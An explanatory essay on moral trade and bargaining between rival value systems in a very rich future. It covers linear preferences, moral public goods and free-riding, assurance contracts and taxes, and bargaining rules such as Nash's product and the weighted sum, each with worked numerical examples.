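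Two views that are highly compatible while everyone is poor could also become incompatible as technology makes possible better uses of resources by each view's standards. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both favour curing diseases. Forethought expects them to disagree once people can design lives for one purpose or the other. A life of maximum pleasure might be an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and on the second view that might be worse than an ordinary life.

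### When one side hates what the other creates

Bliss and Wisdom are indifferent to each other's projects. But deep ecologists want to preserve untouched ecosystems, which contain the suffering that animal welfarists want to end. They can't just divide the land and leave each other alone, because each group would still care what happened on the other's half.

Yet this aversion also gives them more to gain from a compromise. Suppose that each unit one side spends on its favourite use is worth *c* to the other side, where a unit spent on the other side's own favourite use is worth 1. Then *c* is 0 if the sides are indifferent to each other's projects and negative if they are averse to them. If both sides spend *k* units as they like, each ends up with *k*(1 + *c*), while pooling still gives each 2*hk*. So pooling is better if *h* is greater than (1 + *c*)/2. If each side dislikes the other's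 project half as much as it likes its own (*c* = −1/2), the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

Rebecca and Christopher are the extreme case. Each thought the other's donation would do as much harm as their own would do good, so *c* was −1 and the threshold was zero. With the made-up utilities used earlier, $1,000 for Oxfam was worth 0.4 times as much as $1,000 for either donor's own campaign, so they would have had no reason to make the deal if they had been indifferent to each other's campaigns.

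Tomasik suggests hybrids for the ecologists and welfarists that some ecologists might accept, such as lifelike robot animals that stop being able to suffer when a predator eats them, or a virtual wilderness without the suffering. He admits that the robots would probably still suffer to some degree. He notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is glad to know there are real predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with robotic ones. For someone who values nature because it is wild, *h* for a simulation may be close to zero.

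Aversion to bad things can make even a satiable view hard to accommodate. MacAskill considers views on which good things and bad things count separately, each with diminishing returns. Suppose that one flourishing solar system provides at least half the maximum possible value from good things, and that the scale for bad things is the same. If people settled all 10²² stars within reach and used one star's worth of resources for something bad, that would cancel at least half the maximum possible value from good things. Someone with such a view would need very little for their own projects, but would care what everyone else did with all the other stars.

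### Why linear views might become common

Most people's wants are fairly easy to satisfy today, but there are four main arguments that linear views will become much more common. If they do, the difficulties of trade between them would matter more.

One is that people satisfy their other wants first. In a model from Forethought, a person spends money on basics, such as food and shelter, and on simulations of themselves. Spending *x* dollars on basics gives a utility of √*x*, so each dollar adds less than the one before. Each dollar spent on simulations always adds 0.025. Once the person has spent $400 on basics, another dollar of basics would add no more than that, so they spend the rest on simulations. Someone with $400 buys no simulations, someone with $10,000 spends 96 per cent of it on them, and someone with $1 million spends 99.96 per cent.

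If we replace the simulations with altruistic projects, the model seems to predict that very rich people will be very generous. But linear wants can be entirely selfish. Someone might want thousands of years of bliss, or ever more shrines to their own image. Two rivals might each want more galaxy-sized artworks than the other, in which case no hybrid will satisfy them both.

There is also little sign that wealth makes people altruistic today. Billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Forethought estimates that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill notes in a footnote that they probably reinvest most of their income, and that giving may be 20–50 per cent of what they spend. It is unclear what they will eventually do with the money they reinvest, so these figures are weak evidence either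 way.

Another argument comes from population ethics. A view is *separable* if the value of doing good here doesn't depend on how much good there is in distant galaxies or was in the distant past. This is attractive because a doctor deciding whether to save a patient shouldn't need to know how many happy people lived in the Bronze Age. Forethought notes that, among views that satisfy some standard technical conditions, only those that are linear in the number of people at a given level of wellbeing are separable. People who think hard about ethics might therefore end up with linear views if they find such arguments persuasive.

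A stranger argument is that even people who believe in diminishing returns should often act as if their views were linear. On leading theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and it may contain a vast number of other civilisations. If value depends on the total amount of good in the universe, humanity can add only a tiny fraction to that total, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance. Suppose value is the logarithm of the total. If the total starts at 1 unit, the first 50 extra units are worth almost six times as much as the next 50. If it starts at a million, the two batches are worth almost exactly the same.

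*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves a similar result for average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. Considered alone, 2,000 people at wellbeing level 8 are no better than 1,000. But suppose a trillion people elsewhere have an average level of 5. Adding 1,000 people at level 8 raises the overall average by about 3 billionths, and adding 2,000 raises it by about 6 billionths. As the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank additions by summing how far each new life is above the background average, so adding twice as many people at level 8 is twice as good.

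Finally, people with linear views may eventually own most of the resources because they are more willing to take risks. Forethought expects cautious people to trade them most of their resources for safe claims near Earth. Annie's wager on the size of the pie similarly raised her average holdings at Bob's expense. Patient people who save and invest might also gain a growing share, although Forethought notes that there may not be time for this if people settle the most important questions soon.

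### Reasons to expect something else

Linear views favour extreme gambles, which is one reason to reject them. MacAskill compares a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the gamble is vastly better on a linear view. People who find this absurd may conclude that there is a limit to how good things can get.

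A limit on the value of the whole universe wouldn't help much, because humanity's contribution would still be small enough for value to be roughly linear. The limit would have to apply to the difference that humanity makes, and MacAskill thinks such views have serious problems. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One policy adds 5 in either case, so the total will be 5 or 15. Another adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, so the total will be 16 or 6. The second policy offers better totals, with equal chances of 6 and 16 rather than 5 and 15. But someone who thinks that adding 16 is hardly better than adding 5 would choose the first, to avoid the risk of subtracting 4.

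This seems a good objection to the view as a theory of what is best, but a poor reason to expect few people to hold it. Many people care about what happens to their own society and never ask how much good exists beyond it. The separability argument is a weak prediction for the same reason. The arguments from satiation and risk-taking are stronger here because they don't assume that people reason well about philosophy.

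But those arguments assume that people have some linear wants. If all of someone's wants have diminishing returns, they may keep spreading their money across many things however rich they become. They will also be easier to bargain with. If value grows with the square root of resources, for example, a quarter of the resources provides half the value.

Forethought observes that people very rarely start giving a larger share of their money when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. They behave as if they had fixed budgets, perhaps 95 per cent for themselves and 5 per cent for others, whatever the prices. One way to model this is as a bargain between a person's selfish and altruistic parts over how to spend the money. If both parts have the same kind of diminishing returns, the shares stay fixed as the person gets richer. If the altruistic part has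 linear returns and the selfish part logarithmic ones, the altruistic share grows.

Fixed budgets would stop linear preferences from taking over, but how people give away a few hundred dollars may be a poor guide to what they would do if they owned galaxies. Forethought considers linear preferences reasonably likely but says it is massively uncertain.

### How much altruists would start with

If people with linear views can't gain much from each other, how well each view does will depend mainly on what its supporters own before any trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill make the rough guess that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, altruists will be about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. So if one person in a thousand were altruistic, one in a hundred of those with linear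 preferences would be. If nearly all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of all people will have them.

The guess is based on two opposing considerations, not on data. Very few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. If that remained true, altruists would make up a large share of those with linear views. But many other people might come to hold linear views after reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI, and others might become so wealthy that they have only linear wants left to spend on, selfish or not. If everyone's preferences became linear, altruists would lose their advantage and be back to 1 in *N*. Rival altruistic views would also have to divide the altruists' resources, as Bliss and Wisdom do.

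## Paying for what many views value a little

Bliss and Wisdom have little to offer each other unless someone finds a good hybrid, but they may both care slightly about a third thing, such as preventing torture. A *moral public good*, such as relieving poverty or protecting animals, is something that many people value for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Each person may value such a good too little to pay for it alone, yet everyone might get a better outcome by their own values if they all paid.

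How much groups gain from jointly funding something they all value a little depends on how many groups there are. Bliss owns 59.4 units and Wisdom owns 39.6. If each valued a unit spent on preventing torture at a tenth of a unit spent on its own best use, spending all 99 units on preventing torture would be worth only 9.9 to each, far less than each could get by spending its own units on its own best use. If the same 99 units were split equally among 1,000 groups, each with a different best use, each group would own only 0.099 units. A joint project worth 9.9 to each group would then be worth a hundred times what each could get alone.

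As with hybrid goods, *n* equal groups gain if each values the common project more than 1/*n* as much as its own best use of the same resources. But here the groups only need to find something they all value already, rather than invent something that does well on a thousand views at once.

### From poor relief to moral public goods

The idea began as an argument about poverty. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) observed that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally whether he or someone else paid to relieve it. People might all be willing to give, but only if they were assured that everyone else would too. Public pressure can provide that assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one. Although Friedman was a famous advocate of free markets, he accepted this as a reason for the government to guarantee everyone a minimum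 standard of living.

Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, formalized the argument. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. A transfer can benefit both of them, up to the point where Mutt values another dollar for himself as much as another dollar for Jeff. If there were only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money. When there are many rich people, each can leave the giving to the others, and a tax may be the only way for them to get what they all want.

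This case for redistribution assumes that the people who pay care about the people who receive, but it doesn't require anyone to agree about justice or to compare one person's utility with another's. *The Hardest of All the Problems* (Kuehn 2022) describes how the economist James Buchanan first made an even broader argument of this kind, then largely rejected it by the mid-1970s and developed narrower criteria for redistribution.

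Waldmann (2007) noted in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution* that redistribution could be a Pareto improvement even if people gave a stranger's wellbeing only 0.00001 times the weight of their own. Paul Christiano's essay *Moral public goods*, which gave the idea its current name, shows how with the example of a kingdom that has a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants combined. Everyone's welfare is logarithmic in income.

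A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so they value giving a dollar away at only a hundredth of keeping it. If a tax makes all 1,000 nobles give a dollar, each noble loses $1 and the peasants gain $1,000, which the noble values at ten times the loss. A reader worked out that the nobles would accept tax rates of up to 90 per cent, at which point they are about as well off, by their own values, as with no tax. They would most prefer a rate of about 45 per cent, which leaves the nobles and the peasants with equal total incomes.

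Christiano was answering the libertarian David Friedman, who had claimed that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, someone will do it without the state. In Christiano's kingdom, every noble wants the peasants to have more, but none gives them anything. Forethought points out that Friedman's father, Milton, had explained why this happens.

### A million galaxies

Forethought's 2026 note applies the idea to a very rich future. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill theirs with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Both values are linear, and each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the shared good.

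Each person gets a value of 1 if everyone makes simulations and 1,000 if everyone switches, because each then gets a million galaxies' worth of something a thousandth as good.

But each person would do slightly better still by keeping her own galaxy for simulations while the others switched. She would get just under 1,000 from the other 999,999 galaxies and 1 from her own, or about 1,001 in total. If nobody else switched, she would get 1 by making simulations and 0.001 by switching. So refusing is better for her whatever the others do. This is *free-riding*, and if everyone does it, they all end up back at 1. Free-riders can't be excluded from the benefit, because what they value is that the civilisations exist, whether or not they contributed.

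### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

A second example adds a shared good to the earlier model of spending on basics and simulations. Each dollar that anyone spends on the shared good adds 5 × 10⁻¹² to everyone's utility, so the full formula is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is the person's own spending on basics, *y* is their own spending on simulations and *g* is everybody's total spending on the shared good. There is $100 trillion to spend.

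| | One owner | 10 billion owners, acting separately | 10 billion owners, acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a person of moving their next dollar to the shared good | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.05 |
| Spending on basics per person | $400 | $400 | $100 |
| Total spending on basics | $400 | $4 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Total spending on simulations | Nearly $100 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
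| Total spending on the shared good | 0 | 0 | $99 trillion |

A single owner never buys the shared good, because a dollar of simulations is worth five billion times as much to them. People acting separately with $10,000 each make the same choice. When they act together, every other person contributes a dollar for each dollar they put in, so each of their dollars buys $10 billion of the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to them, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. It is also worth at least as much as another dollar of basics once they have spent $100 on basics, since that dollar then adds no more than 0.05.

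Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505, less than a twofold gain, even though spending on the shared good goes from nothing to 99 per cent of the total. The gain is much smaller than in the galaxies example because the coalition is only twice the minimum size. With fewer than five billion people, coordination would achieve nothing, because the shared good would still be worth less than simulations.

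How widely people would need to share power therefore depends on how strongly they prefer their private projects. Forethought is guessing about people who don't exist yet, but thinks they could quite plausibly prefer those projects by a factor of a few thousand or a few million, and somewhat plausibly by a factor of a few billion.

If the model is roughly right, how selfish people are might matter less than which shared goods they care about. If the coalition is large enough, even someone who barely cares about the shared good will vote to spend nearly everything on it, just as someone who cares a lot would. But people could also share a taste for punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because it thinks most people's values are not directly opposed.

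### Why a contract may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to put Friedman's proviso into an *assurance contract*, under which people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. Forethought was at first optimistic about such contracts because very capable AI might make them easy to write and enforce, but it came to doubt that they would stop free-riding.

One stubborn or confused person can block the contract if everyone has to sign. If only 90 per cent have to sign, each person can hope that enough others will, and their own signature makes a difference only if the contract is exactly one short.

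Suppose *N* people decide at the same moment whether to sign, and each signatory pays $1 if at least a fraction *q* of them sign. Each person values a dollar of the shared good at *m* dollars of their own private good. If the contract succeeds, everyone gets *mqN*, and those who signed pay 1. Let *X* be the number of other people who sign. A person is indifferent about signing when

Pr(*X* = *qN* − 1) × (*mqN* − 1) = Pr(*X* ≥ *qN*).

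The left side is the expected gain from supplying the decisive signature, and the right side is the expected cost of paying $1 when the others had already done enough.

With 1,000 people, *m* at 1 per cent and *q* at 90 per cent, a successful contract gives each person $9 of value for $1. In equilibrium each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. (There is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs.)

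With 100 million people and *m* at 0.1 per cent, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. But if *m* is 0.001 per cent, it almost always fails, even though success would give each person $900 of value for $1. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001 per cent, although solving its equation gives about 0.1 per cent. To have an even chance of success, the contract would have to give each person about $3,800 of value for $1.

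Other voluntary schemes have similar problems. A *dominant assurance contract* pays the signatories a little if the deal fails, but people are still tempted to stay out of a deal that will succeed. *Quadratic funding* attracts donors by matching their gifts, so someone has to provide the matching money. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some classes of one-shot schemes, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, and these seem the best place to look for a solution.

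Suppose an organiser could predict everyone's behaviour perfectly. She could write a contract that takes effect only if everyone invited signs it, and invite only those who would sign. But if technology let people change their own values, anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to stop valuing the good the contract would fund. The organiser would then leave that person out, and the others would pay for what that person used to want. Everyone who cares about the good has the same incentive, so they might all stop caring and nobody would pay.

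The organiser could announce that she will invite everyone who ever valued the good, and that the deal will fail if any of them refuses. This removes the incentive to stop valuing the good, as long as she can check what people used to value and announces this before they change. Otherwise they have an incentive to change first, and Forethought suspects that this race to act first has no general solution.

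People can do something similar without editing their minds. *Optimal altruism in public good provision* models contributors who are altruistic but also strategic. When one gives more, the others tend to give less, so it is almost always best for a contributor to act more selfishly than she feels. How much people give is therefore a poor guide to how much they care. Low donations don't prove that a moral public good has few supporters, but for the same reason it is hard to refute the claim that taxpayers secretly want what they are paying for.

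### Donors who already mean to give

The problem is easier to solve when people have already decided to give their money away. Charities often have limited *room for more funding*, which is the amount they can use well in a given period. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could productively use between $78 million and $191 million in 2017. Donors who all admire the same charity may give it more than it can use, or may each wait for the others to give.

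*Economic Design for Effective Altruism* (Peters, 2017) proposes a clearing house to which donors report their budgets and preferences. In the paper's example, three charities can each use $1 and two donors have $1 each. Both donors like charity A best, but the first prefers B to C and the second prefers C to B. It seems fair for each donor to give 50 cents to A and 50 cents to their second choice.

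The first donor can do better by lying. If he claims to like B best, the clearing house may send his whole dollar to B and the other donor's dollar to A. His two favourite charities are then fully funded, and C gets nothing. Standard ways of giving donors an incentive to be honest usually require throwing away some of the money, which Peters considers unacceptable for charity. He is also wary of an earlier design that lets donors refuse to give anything unless others support their favourite charity, because refusing would often work.

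A clearing house therefore needs donors who tell the truth about their preferences. Even then, it only directs money that people were already willing to give, and it would not persuade anyone to give up simulations.

### Norms and taxes

Christiano (2020), in *Distributed public goods provision*, suggests a social norm of giving more, under which people give each public good 100 times what a 1 per cent increase in its funding would be worth to them. If such an increase is worth $2 to you, you give $200. When everyone does this, total funding is 100 times what they would together pay for another 1 per cent. The last 1 per cent is then worth exactly what it costs, so funding is at the efficient level. Newcomers who ignore the norm can't make the original community worse off.

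But even with the norm, giving isn't worthwhile for anyone who cares only about results. The norm works if people want to see themselves as cooperative, or fear what others will think of them. Forethought thinks social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, which is far too few people for a good that each values at a millionth of their private projects. Norms can also form around arbitrary goals, and they are hard to renegotiate if they require too much.

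Taxes work on a much larger scale, because a government can collect them from people who would rather free-ride. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that democratic institutions can keep supplying public goods in the far future, and that people should adapt them rather than design radically new ones. Forethought also currently favours taxation, though it is less confident that nothing better will turn up.

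The tax hurts people who don't value what it pays for. Suppose that one billion of the ten billion people in the model care nothing for the shared good. A tax of $9,900 per person would raise the other nine billion from 260 to 505 but cut the dissenters from 260 to 10. If the government exempted the dissenters, they would stay at 260 and the majority would still get most of its gain, reaching about 456. But everyone else would then have a reason to claim the exemption.

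Friedman worried about a similar danger with the negative income tax, which would top up low incomes with cash. He favoured the policy but feared that a majority might use it to tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and he saw no solution except voters' self-restraint and goodwill. In the case discussed here, a vote on the tax wouldn't protect the dissenters, since they would lose nine to one.

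Governments can also free-ride on each other. Christiano imagines that everyone in the rich countries cares equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might send 10 per cent of its redistribution abroad, though everyone would prefer a treaty committing every country to 50 per cent. This gives Forethought a reason to prefer one government, or a few, to millions of independent ones.

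Some of Christiano's readers doubted that people see foreign aid this way. One asked why countries had done so little to coordinate on it when they had negotiated over pollution and arms control. Another mentioned an international target of 0.7 per cent of national income, but most rich countries have never met it. The first reader also noted that small countries such as Norway and Luxembourg gave the largest shares of their income. The theory seems to predict that large countries would, since each of their taxpayers can count on more fellow contributors. This is some evidence that other motives matter more in foreign aid, although small rich countries differ from large ones in many other ways.

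### Distant agents who decide alike

Forethought also describes *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a route that would need no enforcement. The universe may contain huge numbers of agents too far away for us to affect, and some of them may make decisions much as we do. According to *evidential decision theory*, you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are likely to turn out. Spending a dollar on something you and these agents all value is evidence that they are doing the same, whereas spending it on simulating yourself is evidence that they are simulating themselves, which is worth nothing to you.

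Free-riding disappears, because you can't expect the others to pay while you keep your money. Even a single owner of everything would have a reason to contribute. Suppose a trillion distant agents value the shared good as she does, and she thinks that giving a dollar makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to give one too. Then her dollar is evidence of another $10 billion, the same amount as in the coalition of ten billion people.

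The main objection is that her choice doesn't cause any of those dollars to move. Under *causal decision theory*, people should judge an act by its effects, so she should buy simulations. Philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is right.

Even on evidential decision theory, the size of the multiplier is unclear. It depends on how many correlated agents share the common value compared with how many share the private one. If most of them also share her private value, she gains little by switching. Forethought's note reflects disagreement among its authors about this. Parties to a settlement would have to agree about all of this before they could rely on such cooperation, so it seems safer to treat the cooperation as a bonus.

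### When spreading power backfires

The case for spreading power is less simple than linear values make it look. Suppose instead that people have diminishing returns in both kinds of good, with *u* = √*x* + *k*√*g*, where *x* is now all of a person's private spending. A person stops buying private goods when another dollar would benefit them as much in the shared pot. For one owner, the ratio of shared to private spending is then *k*². For *N* people acting separately, it falls to *k*²/*N*, because each has little money and many unmet private wants. If they act together, it rises to *Nk*².

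When *k* is one half, a single owner of all the resources spends 20 per cent of them on the shared good. If the resources are divided among 100 people, they spend 0.25 per cent in total when acting separately and 96 per cent when acting together. So spreading power raises spending on shared goods if people can coordinate, and lowers it if they can't.

Coordination isn't always enough, though. Suppose there are 150 units of resources, and one unit completely satisfies a person's private wants. A single owner keeps one unit and puts 149 into the shared good. If 100 people own the resources instead, they spend 100 units on their private wants and put only 50 into the shared good. Acting together changes this only if each person values a unit spent on the shared good more than a hundredth as much as filling their own wants, in which case they put in all 150.

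| Preferences | One owner | Many, acting separately | Many, acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, in the model of 10 billion people | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Square roots, 100 people | 20% | 0.25% | 96% |
| Private wants that fill up, weak shared value | 99% | 33% | 33% |
| Fixed budget of 5% for shared goods | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last row shows the fixed-budget pattern that people's giving seems to follow today. Neither coordination nor the distribution of power changes total spending in this case. But Forethought notes that people in its fixed-budget model value their own contribution, not the total. For them, giving is another private good. A clearing house could still help them get more for their 5 per cent.

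For the preferences Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, while spreading power sometimes did, so it is safer to secure the ability to coordinate first. A single owner would also have to value the same shared goods as everyone else, and if she didn't, nobody could outvote her.

### The nationalist's choice

Even perfect coordination doesn't lead people to fund the good that the most people value. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to simulations of himself, 0.01 if it benefits his nation and 0.0001 if it goes to something that everyone in the world values. The world has 10 billion people, a billion of whom are nationalists for the same nation.

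If he joins the other nationalists, each unit he contributes brings a billion units for the nation, worth 10 million to him. If he joins the whole world, each unit brings 10 billion units for the universal good, worth only 1 million to him. He prefers the smaller coalition as long as it has more than 100 million members. In general, joining a group of *S* people who value their project at *v* is better than joining a larger group of *L* people who value theirs at *w* whenever *Sv* is greater than *Lw*.

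Suppose the world consisted of ten such nations. Each would fund its own national project, and everyone would be ten times better off by their own values than if they had all paid for the universal good. Nobody is free-riding, so holding people to their promises through a tax or contract could not improve matters. This is worrying for someone who cares only about the universal good, because mechanisms that overcome selfishness could still leave almost nothing for the thing everyone values.

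## Choosing a bargaining rule and a starting point

The Local group can give anything from 0.4 to 59.4 distant units for the rest of the home unit without making anyone worse off. A *bargaining rule* is a procedure for selecting one of the possible agreements. Most rules measure what each side gains over the default, so the parties have to agree on that starting point as well as on a rule.

To compare the rules, suppose the Local group has given up its distant units, and Bliss and Wisdom have pooled all 99 distant units without deciding who gets what. Bliss has a weight of 0.6 and Wisdom 0.4, in line with what they owned before the trade. Each group values a unit at 1 if it controls it and at 0 if the other does.

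### Four rules

The simplest rule is to multiply each party's utility by a weight, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that is still the main argument for this *weighted sum*. Suppose each party values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the group's collective ranking works the same way. Suppose also that whenever every party is indifferent between two gambles, the collective ranking is too. Then the collective ranking must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and choosing them requires deciding how much a gain in one party's utility counts against a gain in another's.

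In 1950 the mathematician John Nash had found a rule that avoids this comparison. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out his four conditions (axioms):

- Changing the zero point or the unit of a party's utilities makes no difference to the agreement.
- No available option is a Pareto improvement on the agreement.
- Parties in identical positions get the same utility.
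- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference. (Bargaining theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

Only one rule satisfies all four. With two parties, it chooses the option that makes this product as large as possible:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u* is a party's utility from the agreement and *d* is its utility from the default.

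To prove this, we take the option with the largest product of gains over the default, and rescale the utilities so that each party gets 0 from the default and 1 from this option. If the parties can also agree to lotteries, no available option gives them more than 2 in total, because a lottery between such an option and the first one could produce a larger product. Now suppose that every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less were available. The parties would then be in identical positions, so they would have to get 1 each. Removing the options we added doesn't change the result, so they must also get 1 each in the original problem.

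Suppose one deal gives two parties gains of 4 and 4, and another gives them 2 and 6. Nash's rule selects the deal with the largest product of gains, so it selects the first, with a product of 16 rather than 12. Multiplying the second party's utilities by ten would change the products to 160 and 120 but leave the choice the same. The rule favors the first deal because moving to it from the second doubles one party's gain and cuts the other's by only a third.

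*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a version that raises each party's gain to the power of its weight. If Bliss gets *b* of the 99 units and the default is zero for both groups, the rule maximises *b*⁰·⁶ × (99 − *b*)⁰·⁴, which gives 59.4 units to Bliss and 39.6 to Wisdom.

Some theorists reject Nash's last condition because they think the most a party could hope for affects what it is reasonable for it to accept. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with a *monotonicity* condition, roughly that a party should not lose when its opportunities improve. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. With equal weights, both rules split the 99 units evenly. But a group with modest aims does worse under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If Wisdom had no use for more than 50 units, Nash's rule would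 still give each group 49.5, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give Bliss 65.8 and Wisdom 33.2, about two thirds of what each could have had.

*Maximin* chooses the option that leaves the worst-off party as well off as possible. It ignores bargaining power and requires a way to tell which party is worst off.

| Rule | What it must compare between views | What else it needs | Bliss | Wisdom |
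|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Sizes of gains and losses | Weights | 99 | 0 |
| Weighted Nash product | Nothing | Weights and a default | 59.4 | 39.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nothing | A default and each view's best outcome | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Maximin | Levels of utility | – | 49.5 | 49.5 |

### Why the weighted sum gives one side everything

If Bliss gets *b* units, the weighted sum is 0.6*b* + 0.4(99 − *b*), or 39.6 + 0.2*b*. Moving a unit from Wisdom to Bliss adds 0.6 and subtracts 0.4. Because both views are linear, this holds for every unit, so the sum is highest when Wisdom gets nothing.

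If Bliss's weight fell from 0.51 to 0.49, maximizing the weighted sum would move all 99 units to Wisdom, while maximizing the weighted Nash product would move about two. Groups that expected to use the weighted sum would therefore have a strong reason to fight over a small shift in power.

Diminishing returns make the result less extreme. If each group's utility were the square root of its units, the weighted sum would give Bliss 68.5 and Wisdom 30.5, because a group with few units would gain more from another one. With logarithmic utilities the split would be 59.4 to 39.6, the same as under the Nash product with linear utilities. Maximising the weighted Nash product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, so Nash's rule in effect applies diminishing returns to every view's gains.

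A drawback of Nash's rule is that it breaks one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose the two weights are equal. Giving Bliss everything and giving Wisdom everything both have a Nash product of zero, so the rule ranks them equally. It ranks a fair coin toss between them far higher, because each group then expects 49.5 units. Under Harsanyi's assumption, the toss could be no better than the two equally ranked outcomes. Preferring the toss might be irrational for one person, but here two groups have to agree, and neither will give the other the whole pool without getting something in return.

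### If each side can keep what it owns

Treating the units as a shared pool is artificial, because Bliss already owns 59.4 of them and Wisdom owns the other 39.6. If each group can refuse a deal and keep what it owns, Bliss will accept no less than 59.4 and Wisdom no less than 39.6. Those minimums add up to all 99 units, so only one division is acceptable to both groups, and they don't need a bargaining rule to find it. Even under the weighted-sum rule, Wisdom keeps its 39.6 units because it can refuse anything less.

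A rule becomes necessary again when there is a surplus to divide. Suppose Bliss and Wisdom discover a hybrid good that is worth 0.7 of a unit on each view. If each keeps the right to refuse, the rules give these totals, measured in units of each view's own best use:

| Rule | Bliss's total | Wisdom's total |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 59.4 | 39.6 |
| Maximin applied to gains | 75.2 | 55.4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 73.2 | 60.3 |
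| Nash product, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 73.0 | 60.7 |
| Nash product, equal weights | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Weighted sum, or maximin applied to totals | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The weighted sum, which gave Wisdom nothing from the pool, now gives Wisdom as good a result as any rule in the table. It uses all 99 units for the hybrid, because the hybrid scores 69.3 on both views, while using them all for the view with a weight of 0.6 would score only 59.4. Wisdom's total now varies by only 14 units from rule to rule, compared with 49.5 when neither group owned anything, so in this example the minority gains more from the right starting point than from the right rule.

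One argument for equal weights is that Bliss's extra power already gives it a better default, so unequal weights would count that power twice. Kaczmarek and colleagues divide resources in proportion and then use the equal-weight product. But equal weights reward a group for splitting up. If Wisdom became two organisations with the same aims, each with the same weight as Bliss, and the pool had a default of zero, Nash's rule would devote 66 of the 99 units to wisdom instead of 49.5. If the two organisations shared Wisdom's weight of 0.4, the split would not change the allocation.

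Nash's rule also determines how many distant units the Local group gives up in its trade. If the group has no use for distant units, its gain is the same however many it gives up, so the product of the gains is largest when it gives up all 59.4. Suppose instead that it values a distant unit at a hundredth of the home unit, and that Bliss and Wisdom bargain as one party with equal weight. The group then gives up only 20.2, so even a slight interest in the units it trades away gets it much better terms.

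### Putting different views on one scale

The weighted sum and maximin need a common scale, and their results depend heavily on which scale the parties use. Suppose they decided a unit of resources does three times as much good on the Wisdom view as on the Bliss view. The weighted sum would now give Wisdom all 99 units, since 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6. Maximin would give Wisdom only 24.75, because Wisdom would need fewer units to do as well as Bliss. Nash's rule would still give Wisdom 39.6.

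When views share no natural unit, one solution is to rescale each view's utilities so that they have the same spread. *Range normalisation* sets each view's best option at 1 and its worst at 0. *Variance normalisation* gives the options' utilities the same variance on each view. Both methods use only how each view rates the options.

Unfortunately, an option that nobody would choose can change the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is choosing between grant applications and is unsure whether animals count morally. It is easiest to see the problem with their numbers:

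| Application | Utility if all sentient animals count | Utility if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two views equal weight and has received only the first three applications. With range normalisation, the disease project scores 1.4 and the other two score 1 each. Then the rat experiment arrives. It is a terrible option, but it widens the range of scores from 10 points to 70 on the view that animals count, so the normalised differences between the other three projects on that view shrink. Cash now scores 1.86 and the disease project 1.83, so Abdullah switches to cash. He makes the same switch with variance normalisation.

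Measuring the spread only among Pareto-optimal options solves this problem, because it leaves out the rat experiment. Nash's rule needs a similar precaution if its default is the worst available outcome according to each view, because adding the rat experiment then also moves Abdullah from the disease project to cash.

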